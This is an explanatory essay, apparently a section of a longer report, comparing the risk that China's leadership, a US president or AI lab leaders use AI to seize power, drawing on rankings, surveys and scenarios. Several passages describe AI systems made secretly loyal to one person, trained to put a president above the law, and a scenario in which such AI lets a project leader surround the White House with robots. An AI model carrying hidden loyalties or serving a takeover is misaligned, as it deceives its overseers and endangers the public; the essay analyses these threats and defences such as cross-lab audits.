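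Xi Jinping still needs people to carry out his orders. He has repeatedly purged senior generals, including, in October 2025, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. He evidently doesn't trust his generals, and would gain a great deal from soldiers programmed to obey. Davidson thinks outsiders can do little about this, and hopes that other powerful people in countries like China will see the danger in time.

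The shortage of chips limits the Chinese government's power at home less than its power abroad. Monitoring citizens doesn't require the world's best model, and China already has a surveillance system that could use a weaker one. How much the shortage matters abroad depends on how fast AI progresses. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, the first project to build AI as capable as people would determine what happens next for the whole world. A country even a few months behind might have no say. Slower progress would give China time to make its own chips, and Davidson expects China to eventually sell powerful AI to other autocracies.

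China's leadership is probably the greatest danger to people in China. Over decades it could become the greatest danger elsewhere too, but for anyone who expects AI to provide a decisive advantage within a few years, whoever controls the American labs is the greater concern.

### A president and the restraints

A president already commands the army, has legal authority, and has several ways to get AI models. Davidson thinks a handful of competing companies would be in a weak position if a president demanded AI without guardrails. A president can also cut off other people's access. On 12 June 2026, the government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The order did not affect Americans' access, and the president has no comparable power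 over it.

The restraints on the president are the best reason to rank him as a lower risk. In 2026 judges ended most of Trump's tariffs, and voters took Congress from his party. Xi Jinping faces no comparable restraints. Lab leaders are subject to the law, but its main enforcer is the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The risks from the president and from lab leaders are therefore less separate than they appear in the table.

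### Published rankings and probabilities

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a ranking in January 2026. He judged actors by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression, and listed them "in order of severity":

1. The Chinese Communist Party
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

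He ranked China as the greatest risk because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and high-tech surveillance, and he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. Democracies came second because their safeguards assume that repression takes many people, while AI tools need few people to operate them. Other governments that might seize a data centre came third, since they could run frontier models but not develop them. Companies came last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

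Amodei's ranking contradicts the claim that the US executive is the foremost risk, but it has two weaknesses. He placed his own industry last, which he admitted was awkward. He also wrote that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period will probably fall within those years. If so, China would be the worst actor to have in the lead but is unlikely to get there unless America sells it the chips, which he strongly opposes.

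Probability estimates are scarcer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson gives a "very made up" 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years. He imagined a couple of necessary steps, each about 40 per cent likely, which would give 16 per cent, and rounded loosely. He reasoned mostly about chief executives, then wondered whether the figure should be higher because a coup could come from a lab or a president and the two risks add up.

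Forecasting Research surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that three would. Both figures are consistent with each country having an independent chance of 11 or 12 per cent. But that isn't an estimate for the United States, because the eight countries aren't equally fragile and a shock such as rapid AI progress would hit them all at once. With no assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert expected roughly no change.

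Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, asked foreign policy experts about 2035. Three quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 per cent thought AI labs would be the most powerful of them. Only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, which is a reason to worry about labs and governments alike. The survey doesn't establish how a lab ranks against a president, because a company can gain leverage over a government and still be much weaker than it.

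### Is an elected government the safer custodian?

Some people accept that a president could misuse AI and still want the government to control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and argued that this was the least bad option. He thought that if a private lab built superintelligence, its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government. He wanted "a sane chain of command" whichever party held the White House.

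Aschenbrenner's best argument is that the government has stronger institutional checks than AI labs do. He wrote that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but constitutional checks have prevented this for centuries. The labs' special governance structures, he wrote, collapsed the first time anyone tested them, which is a fair description of what happened at OpenAI. The country also doesn't keep nuclear weapons safe by letting several companies have their own arsenals. Voters can dismiss a president, whereas even shareholders can't outvote the founders at Anthropic and Meta.

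But one of the checks Aschenbrenner lists is generals refusing illegal orders, and the record of human soldiers is weak evidence of how automated ones would behave. The nuclear comparison is also weak, because a president can't use a warhead to audit opponents or read their messages. Controlling the arsenal therefore adds little to presidential power at home, while AI could add a great deal. A president can also order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval.

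Voters can dismiss a president, but at most once, after four years. A chief executive has no fixed term, but customers can leave at any time, rivals can hire the company's staff and prosecutors can bring charges. The case for government control is therefore strong if one company has a monopoly and much weaker if several labs compete and the law can be enforced against them. Elected officials could also control the military's AI without controlling all AI development.

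### One government project or several labs

Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, with Congress paying. The idea has official support. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calling in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project. The paper also suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model.

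Supporters hope that a single project would end the race between American labs and protect model weights from Chinese spies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds both benefits uncertain. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights, and government rules could slow the race between separate labs.

The effect on power is clearer. With one project, nobody outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the project wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. A president could also supervise one project more tightly than five. Designers could add checks, such as letting other companies sell access to the models, but officials could drop a policy more easily than a company can ignore a competitor. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is probably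 net bad, and says anyone very confident that it would be good "shouldn't be". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which sets out what a national project would need, also warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

A single national project would give a president the one thing he now lacks, but someone else might benefit. In a scenario in Forethought's study of coups, the US government merges frontier AI into Project Prometheus and puts a scientist, Nathan Reeves, in charge. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it make every later system, including the army's, secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots.

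Davidson does think a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the present arrangement, in which little constrains either the labs or a president's demands on them. But he prefers several regulated labs. Two labs could check each other's models for hidden loyalties, and a military robot could run on one lab's AI while another lab's AI had the power to shut it down.

### A president and a lab acting together

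A president and a chief executive who cooperated could each provide what the other lacked, and they would no longer check each other's power. Suppose a lab trained the government's AI agents to put the president's instructions above the law. In return, the president could steer contracts and chips to that lab, classify the arrangement and promise pardons for federal crimes. Anthropic refused the president's requests, but this lab would not, and the Justice Department would no longer investigate it.

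Companies and the government can cooperate for a long time when both keep it secret. Telegraph companies gave the government copies of Americans' messages for thirty years. Cooperation can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. Under Joe Biden, officials urged social media companies to take down posts about Covid-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to these efforts, six to three, because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals.

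Such alliances can also break. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and then helped run the Department of Government Efficiency. In June 2025 they quarrelled in public. Trump threatened Musk's government contracts, and Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then backed down. Partners in a takeover would have more to fear from each other, because the lab might have made the AI secretly loyal to itself, and the president could order the arrest of the lab's leaders.

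Ranking single actors therefore misleads in one respect, because the worst case may be an alliance between two of them. Governing Transformative AI describes the danger as AI combined with some other advantage, such as a security apparatus or a dominant market position, and an alliance could have both. Hadshar argues that economic, military and ideological power all tend to turn into political power, so an actor that starts out as the richest may gain political power too.

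For many safeguards, it hardly matters which actor is the greatest risk. Outside tests for hidden loyalties would detect a model secretly loyal to a president as well as one secretly loyal to a chief executive. The ranking matters when a protection against one actor strengthens another. Stix and colleagues recommend that labs tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do, which would make it harder for a lab to gain power unseen. But unless labs also had to tell Congress, this would give the executive branch knowledge that Congress and the public lack.
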